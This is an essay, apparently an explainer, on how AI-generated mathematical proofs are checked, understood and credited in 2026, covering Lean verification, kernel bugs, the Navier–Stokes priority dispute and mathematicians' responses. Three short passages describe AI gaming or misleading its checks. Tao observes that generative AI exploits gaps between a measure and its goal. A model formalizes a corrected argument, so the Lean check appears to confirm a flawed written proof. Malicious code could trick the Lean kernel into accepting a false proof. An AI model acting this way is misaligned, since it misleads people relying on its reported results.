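Someone who has paid a few hundred dollars for an AI-generated proof still has to check whether it is correct. By November 2026, a computer could often do this within days once somebody had translated the proof into Lean. Understanding why the theorem is true took people much longer, and mathematicians disagreed about how much AI could help.

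### Why refereeing stays slow

AI can draft a paper in an afternoon, but a referee still needs as much time to read it as before. Smooth prose can make refereeing harder, as it did with the SODA submission, where expert reviewers did not notice that the later proofs were empty.

If AI makes papers quicker to write but not to read, refereeing can fall behind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a narrow field has 20 referees who each review six papers a year. With two referees per paper, they can handle 60 papers a year, which is enough for 50 submissions. If AI doubles submissions to 100 a year, the backlog grows by 40 papers a year, and after three years a new paper has to wait two years. Adding referees wouldn't fix this quickly, because training them also takes years.

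In his March conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Tao made this point more broadly, saying that because of AI, ideas now took almost no effort to generate and the bottleneck was verifying and evaluating them. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* also reports his comparison of journals and conferences to narrow old streets, which suit people on foot but clog up when cars arrive. Tao would rather build new roads than redesign the cars. His examples are large challenges in which proof assistants check the entries, and libraries of rough AI proofs that people refine later.

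Tao was talking about scientific theories in general, most of which computers can't verify. How far his claim holds in mathematics depends on what a Lean check covers.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, explained how to judge AI-generated Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from 12 November. Buzzard's four questions are roughly these:

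1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not an altered version of it?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean itself?

Software can answer most of the last three, but the first needs a person who knows both Lean and the subject. Because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, Lean accepts this theorem:

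`theorem no_gap (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a - b = 0 := Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le h`

Anyone who reads the minus sign as ordinary subtraction will think Lean has verified the absurd claim that a − b is zero whenever a is at most b. The proof is valid, but the minus sign in it stands for a different operation.

Buzzard's example is a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard typed it for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The faulty statement still compiles, because compiling a statement only shows that it makes grammatical sense, but no proof of it could compile.

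People usually notice that kind of mistake because the search for a proof fails. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *a* to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such number exists. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the user might believe that AI had solved a famous problem.

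A statement is easier to check when more of its definitions are already in Mathlib, which experts have vetted. The October theorem about zeros of the zeta function takes nine lines to state, according to Leech and colleagues. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups is harder still to check. The file containing its statement draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition of one group would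 probably have made the classification false, but it gives less assurance than people expect from a formal proof.

Compiling can also be a practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard could check the code only after the company provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

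### Bugs and cheating

Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof. Only the kernel has to be right, whatever software found the proof. A June presentation by Lean (2026) lists several other kernels, written independently and in different programming languages. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

In July 2026 people found two bugs in Lean's main kernel. The release notes from Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use this bug to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Such a program already had cruder ways to cheat, so the bug added little danger.

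The second bug led Lean to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof", which had no visible gaps, on 25 July. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it relied on an error in how the kernel handled one type of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

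A tool called comparator protects against most of these tricks. The user supplies a trusted file containing only the statement, and comparator checks in a sealed-off environment that the untrusted code proves exactly that statement. According to its documentation on Lean's package site, this check assumes that the environment stays sealed and that the kernel is correct. If the user switches on a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

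People checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis more thoroughly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files had compiled by the afternoon of the release, and that one independent kernel then accepted the exported proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that have been formally proved, relative to standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. The computers that ran these checks could still have bugs, but a human-refereed proof of similar length would leave far more room for error.

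### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Lean checks the code, so it may establish nothing about the paper that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true claim that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a proof based on factorizing p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorization is wrong. At x = 0, p is 1 but the product is −1. They asked the model to put this argument into Lean. It used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned code that compiled. Someone who saw only the successful check might think it had confirmed the written proof.

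The same thing happens on a larger scale in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and its proof is somewhat different. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative version in another project will have to check it by hand.

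They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving ambiguities in general is harder than any standard uncomputable problem. An expert can still compare one paper with one Lean file, though for a paper of a hundred pages or more this may take about as long as refereeing it.

### The record of the October release

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier research. They found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the release, but nobody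 had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A month later, on 12 November, Buzzard put the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%, much the same as before, and still listed only the three withdrawals. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves an impressive corollary from the middle of the paper. It does not prove the conjecture, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

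If each of the 290 theorems corresponds to one paper, about 250 papers, or 35% of the release, have Lean code that at least states the main result. This fits Quanta Magazine's estimate on 11 November that about a third of the results had formal proofs. Many of those had not been through all four of Buzzard's tests either, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

The withdrawn and repaired proofs make up about 2% of the papers, but this counts only the errors that people noticed in four days. The true rate is probably higher among the papers without Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in the guide *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of those papers "could have issues".

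Errors matter more when papers rely on one another. The October proof about equations with solutions in fractions is 62 pages long and uses two other new results from the release. No one had confirmed either result by 10 October. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 86%.

### How the price of formal checking fell

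In 2020 Johan Commelin considered formalizing a theorem by Peter Scholze, a German Fields medallist. Commelin thought the work could take a year or more, and Quanta Magazine (2021) described the fear that other mathematicians would be indifferent to the result, since Scholze had already proved the theorem. But Scholze was not entirely sure of his proof, and he said publicly that checking it was important.

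By November 2026, Anthropic's agents could formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day, almost nine times faster than in September. In early November, after its work on finite simple groups, Axiom Math formalized the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with the company's formalizations.

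Old proofs that people had struggled to check also benefited. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof followed on 10 November 2026.

These projects used teams of agents that few mathematicians could afford, but smaller projects have become much more accessible. The post *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. If the necessary definitions are in Mathlib, checking a typical paper may now cost less than a specialist's time to referee it. Buzzard, who introduced the post, would not have believed in 2024 that this would be possible two years later.

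AI can also help people find errors without Lean. When Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page human-written draft on the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours of the posting, several people had contacted Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. Such checks can reveal errors but cannot certify that none remain.

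Easier formalization may create new problems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply worried by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They write that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. The classification of finite simple groups suggests one way such damage could occur. If later proofs build on thousands of lines of definitions that nobody has read, a mistake in one of them could go unnoticed and be hard to correct.

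Tao's March claim therefore needs updating. Verification is still a bottleneck for papers without Lean code and for theorems that take thousands of lines to state. When a theorem has a short statement and a complete formal proof, a computer can now do most of the checking, and the slow part is understanding the argument.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, an American Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians' purpose is to produce understanding. He asked "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" in place of the question of what mathematicians accomplish. *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes long passages from his essay.

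One of Thurston's examples is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer calculation too long for anyone to follow, and people argued about the proof for years. Thurston thought they argued mostly because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, even though they already knew that it was.

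Thurston expected formal proof to clarify mathematics and predicted that interactive proof software would become part of a mathematician's normal working environment. But he considered proofs that people can understand and check more important, and he thought the emphasis on credit for theorems slowed progress by undervaluing everything else mathematicians do.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a September guest post on Tao's blog, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack the relevant understanding usually ask the wrong question, so a correct answer to it will not help them much. His argument would apply even to an engineer who needs only a yes or no and may not care about the explanation. It is convincing for new applications, where the problem is still vague, but less so when a precise specification already exists.

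Understanding also shapes how people write proofs. A post in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive points out that researchers' experience influences how they order an argument and which notation they choose, and that a machine-generated proof can pass every test without reflecting such experience.

### Cohn's debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but make later work harder. Cohn's title applies the term to mathematics, where the shortcut is a proof that nobody has digested. The problem counts as solved, but people who want to build on the solution have to do the work that its producer skipped.

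Cohn describes many AI solutions as cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary complications. They may be correct and contain important new ideas, but they can be awful to read. Human work often goes through the same stage, but mathematicians usually try to improve it. Even with a clear write-up, other people have to reconstruct the ideas for themselves before they can use them.

Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, a deep claim about the equation a + b = c, shows what can happen when other mathematicians can't understand a claimed proof. Cohn, who has not studied the papers, assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. The wider community has never been able to follow it, so it has had much less influence than a proof of that conjecture should have. A Lean proof would settle whether Mochizuki was right, but people still wouldn't be able to use the ideas.

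A simple calculation shows when it is worth paying the debt. Suppose a rough proof takes R hours to understand, a good exposition takes D hours to write, and the exposition takes r hours to read. For n readers, the exposition saves time overall if

$$D + n\,r < n\,R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{D}{R-r}.$$

If a rough proof takes each reader 200 hours to understand, a clear exposition takes 20, and writing the exposition takes 900 (all invented figures), the exposition saves time overall once it has more than five readers. But no single reader has a reason to write it, because working through the rough proof takes only 200 hours. Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a result than for discovering it, which makes the problem worse.

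The calculation also suggests that many proofs don't need a clear exposition. If only two people will ever want to know how a minor lemma works, they might as well read the rough proof. When hundreds of results arrive at once, mathematicians first have to decide which ones deserve an exposition.

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao also warned that an AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He did not expect a solution to transform weather forecasting or climate models, because engineers already know well what their simulations can and can't do. He thought its main value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it. Studying the proof afterwards would not fully undo the harm, since people may be less willing to spend years exploring a problem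 that already has an answer.

### Three proofs at different stages

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The first is a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid, can break down in finite time with no outside force. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written it up for human readers as well as in Lean.

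A similar result followed for the Navier–Stokes equations, where the fluid has friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster's paper was technically readable, and experts could see the strategy. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao thought the paper still needed work to be a properly written proof.

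The third was the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. The ranking reflects how much people had done to make the results readable. It does not separate human mathematics from AI mathematics, because AI contributed heavily to all three.

Checking and understanding an AI-generated proof can take a long time, even for people who helped find it. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent several weeks reworking the AI's arguments for an earlier result on the Euler equations, but outside events forced them to publish in September before they had finished. Tao learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster over the phone, which he called a refreshing change from communicating through AI.

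### Two weeks with the Riemann proof

Alpöge published no paper on the Riemann hypothesis because, according to Torres, the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish one.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original 17 million. At 40 lines to a page, it would fill 1,900 pages. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the proof, and all six accepted it. The check took about five hours.

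Sernau's group also made a 300,000-line version, which it called the readable edition. Packing several steps into one command shortens Lean code but often makes it harder to follow, so line count is a poor measure of how easy a proof is to understand. Still, the rewrite shows that very little of the original's length was necessary, which makes the proof look much less forbidding than it did at first.

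Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, has gone furthest in explaining the argument. He used Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write a guide in the style of classical number theory. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide concentrates on the Riemann zeta function and leaves out the related functions that the full proof covers.

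The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. The inequality limits the size of a weighted sum over the powers of primes (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on), and the guide proves the estimates from known theorems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical language but does not prove any of them outright. The Lean proof is complete, so these unproved hypotheses are gaps in the guide's explanation, not in the proof itself. The guide also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

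Within two days, mathematicians could see the overall structure of the argument and had a list of what remained to be explained, along with Alpöge's account of how the proof extends Stepanov's method of forcing repeated roots. Tao's first impression was that the proof drew on the full power of the Langlands program, a network of connections between number theory and symmetry that few people know well. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. Tao also expected it to take some time but thought having a human author to ask would help.

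Mathematicians understood the unit distance counterexample much faster, improving on it and adapting its main technique within weeks. An AI-generated proof can therefore be fairly easy to understand if it is short and uses ideas that specialists recognize.

### Barak on abstraction

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, believes that people will be able to keep up with AI-generated mathematics. In *Math after AI*, published on Windows on Theory, he points out that relativity and quantum mechanics took some of the best minds in history hundreds of years to develop, yet universities routinely teach them to undergraduates. Human brains have hardly changed in that time, but students can learn these theories because people have invented abstractions that compress what earlier generations learned. Barak expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way.

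Quadratic equations give a simple example of such compression. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi did not use negative numbers, so he treated x² + bx = c, x² + c = bx and x² = bx + c as different problems, each with its own method. With negative numbers and modern notation, all three become ax² + bx + c = 0, and students learn one formula:

$$x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a}$$

The new concepts shortened the old explanations and also removed the need for separate cases. Students who know the formula can solve equations that al-Khwarizmi would have considered meaningless.

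Barak accepts that people may not follow every step of a proof in future, just as nobody now checks by hand that a program has multiplied two large numbers correctly. That would work for the parts of the Riemann proof that are routine calculations, but identifying those parts takes some understanding of the proof.

Difficult mathematics has repeatedly become teachable, which is good historical support for one point in Barak's argument. The historical support is weaker on timing. Algebra took centuries to simplify, and the people who simplified it had used the older methods for years. A model that produces hundreds of results in a few weeks leaves much less time for each one.

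Some evidence already suggests that AI can do part of the digesting. Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide both relied on it, and both appeared within five days. Two months earlier, Cohn wrote that current models were much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. That could change quickly, as AI's ability to prove theorems did. Cohn's more lasting objection is that nobody learns a subject deeply by absorbing explanations, however good. If so, people will still have to spend time working through textbooks, even if AI writes all of them.

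OpenAI seems to expect that both kinds of work will be necessary. In its October announcement, it promised better exposition in future releases and funding for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results.

### Evidence that could settle the question

A controlled experiment could test how well AI explains proofs. Researchers could choose several AI-generated theorems and get two expositions of each, one by AI alone and one by a specialist. They would randomly assign graduate students to read one or the other for the same number of hours, then ask them to find a planted error and prove a variation of the theorem without AI. If students did as well with the AI's version, Barak's view would look much stronger. If they found it clearer but did worse on the new problem, that would support Cohn's view.

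The Riemann proof will be a slower test. Perelman posted his work on the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians had published detailed book-length accounts by about 2006 or 2007. If specialists can teach the Riemann proof from start to finish by 2029 or 2030, mathematicians will have taken about as long to understand it as they took with Perelman's, even though the original text is far longer. It would be particularly informative if somebody replaced Rubinstein's 13 hypotheses with one new concept that explained them all, and if a clear record showed whether a person or an AI had thought of it.

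If an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, citation counts would be a poor measure of how well mathematicians understood the proof, because the many authors who had assumed the hypothesis could cite the theorem without reading the proof. Counting papers that adapt the proof's methods to a different problem would be more useful. But an AI system could write those papers too, so researchers would also have to ask the human authors to explain the method at a blackboard.

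## How has cheap proof changed the reward for solving open problems?

Before 2026, a mathematician who solved a famous problem could expect a better job, and other mathematicians could expect a new idea to come with the solution. AI has weakened both expectations. The answer to an open problem is still as useful, but it is no longer good evidence that somebody has understood something new. People who find a promising question also have more reason to keep it to themselves.

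### What a solution used to return

The direct reward for a theorem was tiny: years of work might add a single line to a CV, as Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration*, a commentary on recommendations about AI that mathematicians published in June 2026. Standing in the field, conference invitations, grants and tenure came later and mattered more, but they all depended on other people crediting the author, often by citing the paper. AI-generated proofs may leave out such citations, and Bachman expects credit for human proofs to erode even if AI developers have the best intentions.

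Solutions also benefited people other than the solver, and some of those benefits remain when a machine supplies the solution. One is knowing that the result is true. A month before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Buckmaster (2026) wrote in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* that a certified proof would make thousands of conditional theorems unconditional. A proof has this effect whether a person or a machine finds it.

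New techniques also remain a reward for solving open problems, provided that people can extract them from the proofs. Researchers adapted the method behind the unit distance counterexample to another conjecture in about a week, but the Riemann proof will take much longer to exploit.

A student who spends two years on a hard problem learns which methods fail and why, and often picks up skills that are useful elsewhere. If a model solves the problem in an afternoon, the student gets the theorem without that training.

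A solution also suggested that the solver was talented and that the idea behind the proof was powerful. David Bessis thinks AI has broken this signal.

### Bessis on the theorem economy

In April 2026, Bessis argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians create value mainly by inventing concepts but are rewarded only for proving theorems. Rewarding theorems worked because solving a hard problem usually required a new concept. Bessis compares a solved conjecture to a cryptographic proof that the solver had made a conceptual advance.

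His main example is his own career. He considers two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal to be among his most original work. They made the preprint's main theorem easy to prove. He then used one of them in a more tedious paper to settle a well-known conjecture, and that paper made his reputation. He describes the David who solved the conjecture as "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, though the system rewarded the right person in the end because he had done both.

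With AI, whoever develops a concept can easily be different from whoever uses it to solve a problem. Suppose one mathematician states a problem, a second develops a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem. The third gets the credit. Bessis calls the stock of such unnoticed connections the "Overhang" and expects it to be gigantic. A professional mathematician has typically read a few hundred papers out of millions, while a developer can train a model on all of them. He fears that people will do the slow work of adding to the stock and AI systems will keep using it to solve the problems first.

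Before AI-generated proofs, claiming a result could also stop others from working on it. Bessis found what he considers his best theorem just before his last invited conference talk, and announced it in a remark at the bottom of the final slide. He had already left academia and never wrote down the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would, but later realized that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive.

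He sees the same thing in the formalization of Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs by the startup Math Inc. Volunteers from the Mathlib community had been working on the formalization for years. The company built on their work, went quiet, and then announced a finished proof of about 200,000 lines that was unsuitable for Mathlib. Someone still had to turn it into reusable mathematics, but the reward for being first was gone. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalization, advised young people to choose "less shiny projects that are less likely to be destroyed".

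Bessis was probably too pessimistic about the most famous results. He imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he did not expect exactly that. Seven months later a 17-million-line proof appeared, but within five days people had produced a far shorter version and a guide to the argument. People will clean up a proof when it is famous enough or when AI makes the work easy. Neither condition holds for a minor theorem in an unfashionable field if an expert must still spend a month on the AI's rewrite.

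Mathematicians also disagree about how much the theorem economy dominated. One professor commented under Bessis's essay that the mathematicians they knew cared more about what a person brought to their intellectual community, but added that this might be because they weren't trying to solve very old conjectures. Bessis's description fits competition for the top research jobs better than the whole profession.

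### When the measure becomes the target

Tao reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that theorems were ever a currency. In his view, solved problems were a good proxy for the health of mathematics only while the field's goals advanced together. In August he linked the breakdown of this proxy to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

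If a department solved ten hard problems in 2015, an outsider could reasonably guess that it had also developed a few new methods and trained several students. The same guess would be wrong if the department bought ten solutions from an AI company in 2026.

Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at finding gaps between a measure and what people wanted to measure. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue achievements they can demonstrate and quote. OpenAI, for example, paid to solve the Navier–Stokes problem to show what its model could do. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and the company said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

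By October, Tao considered problem-solving a misaligned proxy and thought continuing to optimize it blindly was "actively harmful". Collas puts less of the blame on AI, arguing that mathematicians had long confused theorems with understanding and that easily produced proofs only exposed the confusion.

### Can mathematicians run out of good problems?

On 8 September, Tao warned that people were mining good open problems in a non-renewable way. A good problem has connections to other questions and is neither too easy nor too hard for existing methods. Tao argued that good problems can run short even though there are infinitely many problems, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of π, for example, but the answer would probably teach nobody anything.

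Mathematicians slowly find the problems that need a new idea, partly by noticing where their methods fail. If AI solves almost everything in an area within hours, they can no longer use difficulty to find those problems. Peter Scholze, whom Bessis quotes, cares most about definitions but thinks that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought, without problems that force a new concept to emerge.

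Whether the supply really shrinks depends on how many new problems each solution suggests. Suppose mathematicians find a good problems a year independently, they and AI solve r a year, and each solution leads to b new good problems on average. The yearly change in the stock is

$$a - (1-b)\,r.$$

Suppose a field solves 100 good problems a year (r), each solution leads to an average of 0.8 new ones (b), and another 20 a year come from other sources (a). With these invented numbers, the stock of good problems stays constant. If AI raises r to 400 and nothing else changes, the stock falls by 60 a year, so a field with 600 good problems would run out in ten years. If b also drops to 0.3, because nobody studies most of the solutions, the problems would last just over two years. But if b is above 1, solving problems faster makes the stock grow faster.

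Nobody has measured b, and the disagreement about depletion is largely about the value of b. The view that problems are unlimited is stronger than the objection about digits of π suggests. By Tao's own criterion, whether a problem is good depends on the available methods, so a better method can turn a hopeless question into a good one. In his October talk he stressed that the difficulty of problems has no upper limit and that the frontier would always expand. This is compatible with his warning in September if the expansion is slow, because a field could have an endless future supply of good problems and still have too few for its students next year.

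### Why researchers might hide their questions

If anyone with enough computing power can solve a well-chosen problem, the difficult part is choosing it. Tao concluded that identifying a promising problem had become the scarce resource, and that researchers might now gain by keeping promising directions to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science.

The risk is scooping, which means publishing a result that somebody else was still working on. Scooping is much older than AI, but a rival used to need months to catch up. Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone. Discussing it openly would raise the chance of a solution to 50%, but there is then a probability q that somebody else gets there first. The researcher's own chance of being first after sharing is

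$$0.5\,(1-q),$$

which beats 30% only if q is below 40%. At q = 10%, sharing is clearly better. At q = 60%, it cuts the researcher's chance to 20%, even though the problem itself is more likely to be solved.

Mathematicians who keep unpublished ideas from colleagues may still expose them to AI companies, because getting AI's help usually means typing those ideas into a company's product. Buckmaster accuses these companies of a serious conflict of interest, because they use internal models that their customers can't buy to compete with those customers. Mathematicians could keep their ideas private by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines, but they would probably have to accept a weaker model.

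### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The best-known scooping dispute of 2026 concerned the equation for the velocity u of a fluid with constant density:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f$$

Here p is the pressure, ν measures the fluid's friction and f is an outside force. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations. One way to resolve the Millennium problem was to find a smooth force f that makes a fluid with friction reach infinite speed in finite time.

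Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed the approach, which Quanta Magazine traces to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. They layered infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination blew up. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, but the force it needed was too rough for the Millennium problem.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked to remove that roughness, in what Buckmaster called a purely personal collaboration. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They were still trying to make it readable when a rumour about their work spread. On 1 September OpenAI heard that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and it set its new internal model to work on all the ones still open. About 100 agents first found a breakdown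 of the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, and by 5 September the agents had solved Navier–Stokes with a smooth force.

The two sides spoke on 6 September. Late the next day, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results early, with a statement in which Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the writing. OpenAI announced its own proof about 12 hours later. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* contrasts Buckmaster's account with that of Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who led the talks.

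| Disputed point | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. He said a joint rewrite of OpenAI's proof would be simpler if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. |
| Buckmaster's career | Bubeck responded to the prospect of public criticism with a threat, asking why Buckmaster would ruin his career. | Bubeck apologized for a very poor choice of words, which he says he retracted at once. He says Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. |
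| Human input | Bubeck claimed there was very little, but a whole team had tried several approaches. | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. |
| Use of the pair's work | They had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout. Buckmaster asked if the model had trained on them and got no answer. | Nobody at OpenAI, and none of the agents, saw the work before its release. |

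OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also says that the company offered to recognize the pair's priority by letting them publish first, suggesting that they receive the prize, and making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes paper. Buckmaster declined the offers he received. He wrote that he wasn't accusing anyone and didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data.

Outsiders can't check what people said in private, but OpenAI's published account describes the human input. Its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, passed the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and used Codex to combine the groups' best insights. The staff did a good deal of management but, as far as the account shows, contributed no fluid dynamics, so each side's description is fair under its own definition of "input".

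The question about data is harder to answer. Buckmaster was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's solution used an outside force, because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route. But OpenAI says it assigned agents to every official version of the problem, including those with a force, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. They could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers there. OpenAI concedes it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. TNW suggests the answer depends on which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

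Both sides agree that OpenAI started work because of a rumour, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge lost the weeks they had wanted for a proper write-up. The two had not solved the problem that the rumour credited them with solving.

The case also fits Bessis's worry about who gets the reward. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa said, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves." Experts could trace the idea to its source within a day, but this was one of the most closely watched problems in mathematics. Few of the hundreds of results in October got as much attention.

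### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argued that famous problems had served as landmarks because solving one was a sure sign of new insight, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

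The medallists called students and ideas the profession's most precious resources. Supervisors often suggest problems mainly to develop a student's skills, so a student can lose a training exercise when AI solves the problem, even if the theorem is unimportant. The medallists also complained that rushed announcements left no time to isolate new methods or cite earlier work, which raised questions of plagiarism. In their view, ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians developed them.

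The declaration contains no specific demands, such as a ban or a delay before publication, and its signatories accept that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine study. They wrote it within about a week without consulting widely, which Tao regretted. They had also done better than almost anyone under the old system of rewards, which might bias them in favour of that system, but they have secure careers and little to gain personally from protecting jobs.

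The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) went much further after the October release. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it stated on 7 October. It called the release of over 700 files a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its complaint about norms has some basis, since AGMAI had asked companies not to test advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The AHM also claimed that the release didn't advance mathematics, which is much harder to defend, since Frank Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in the papers even though he called them "atrociously written".

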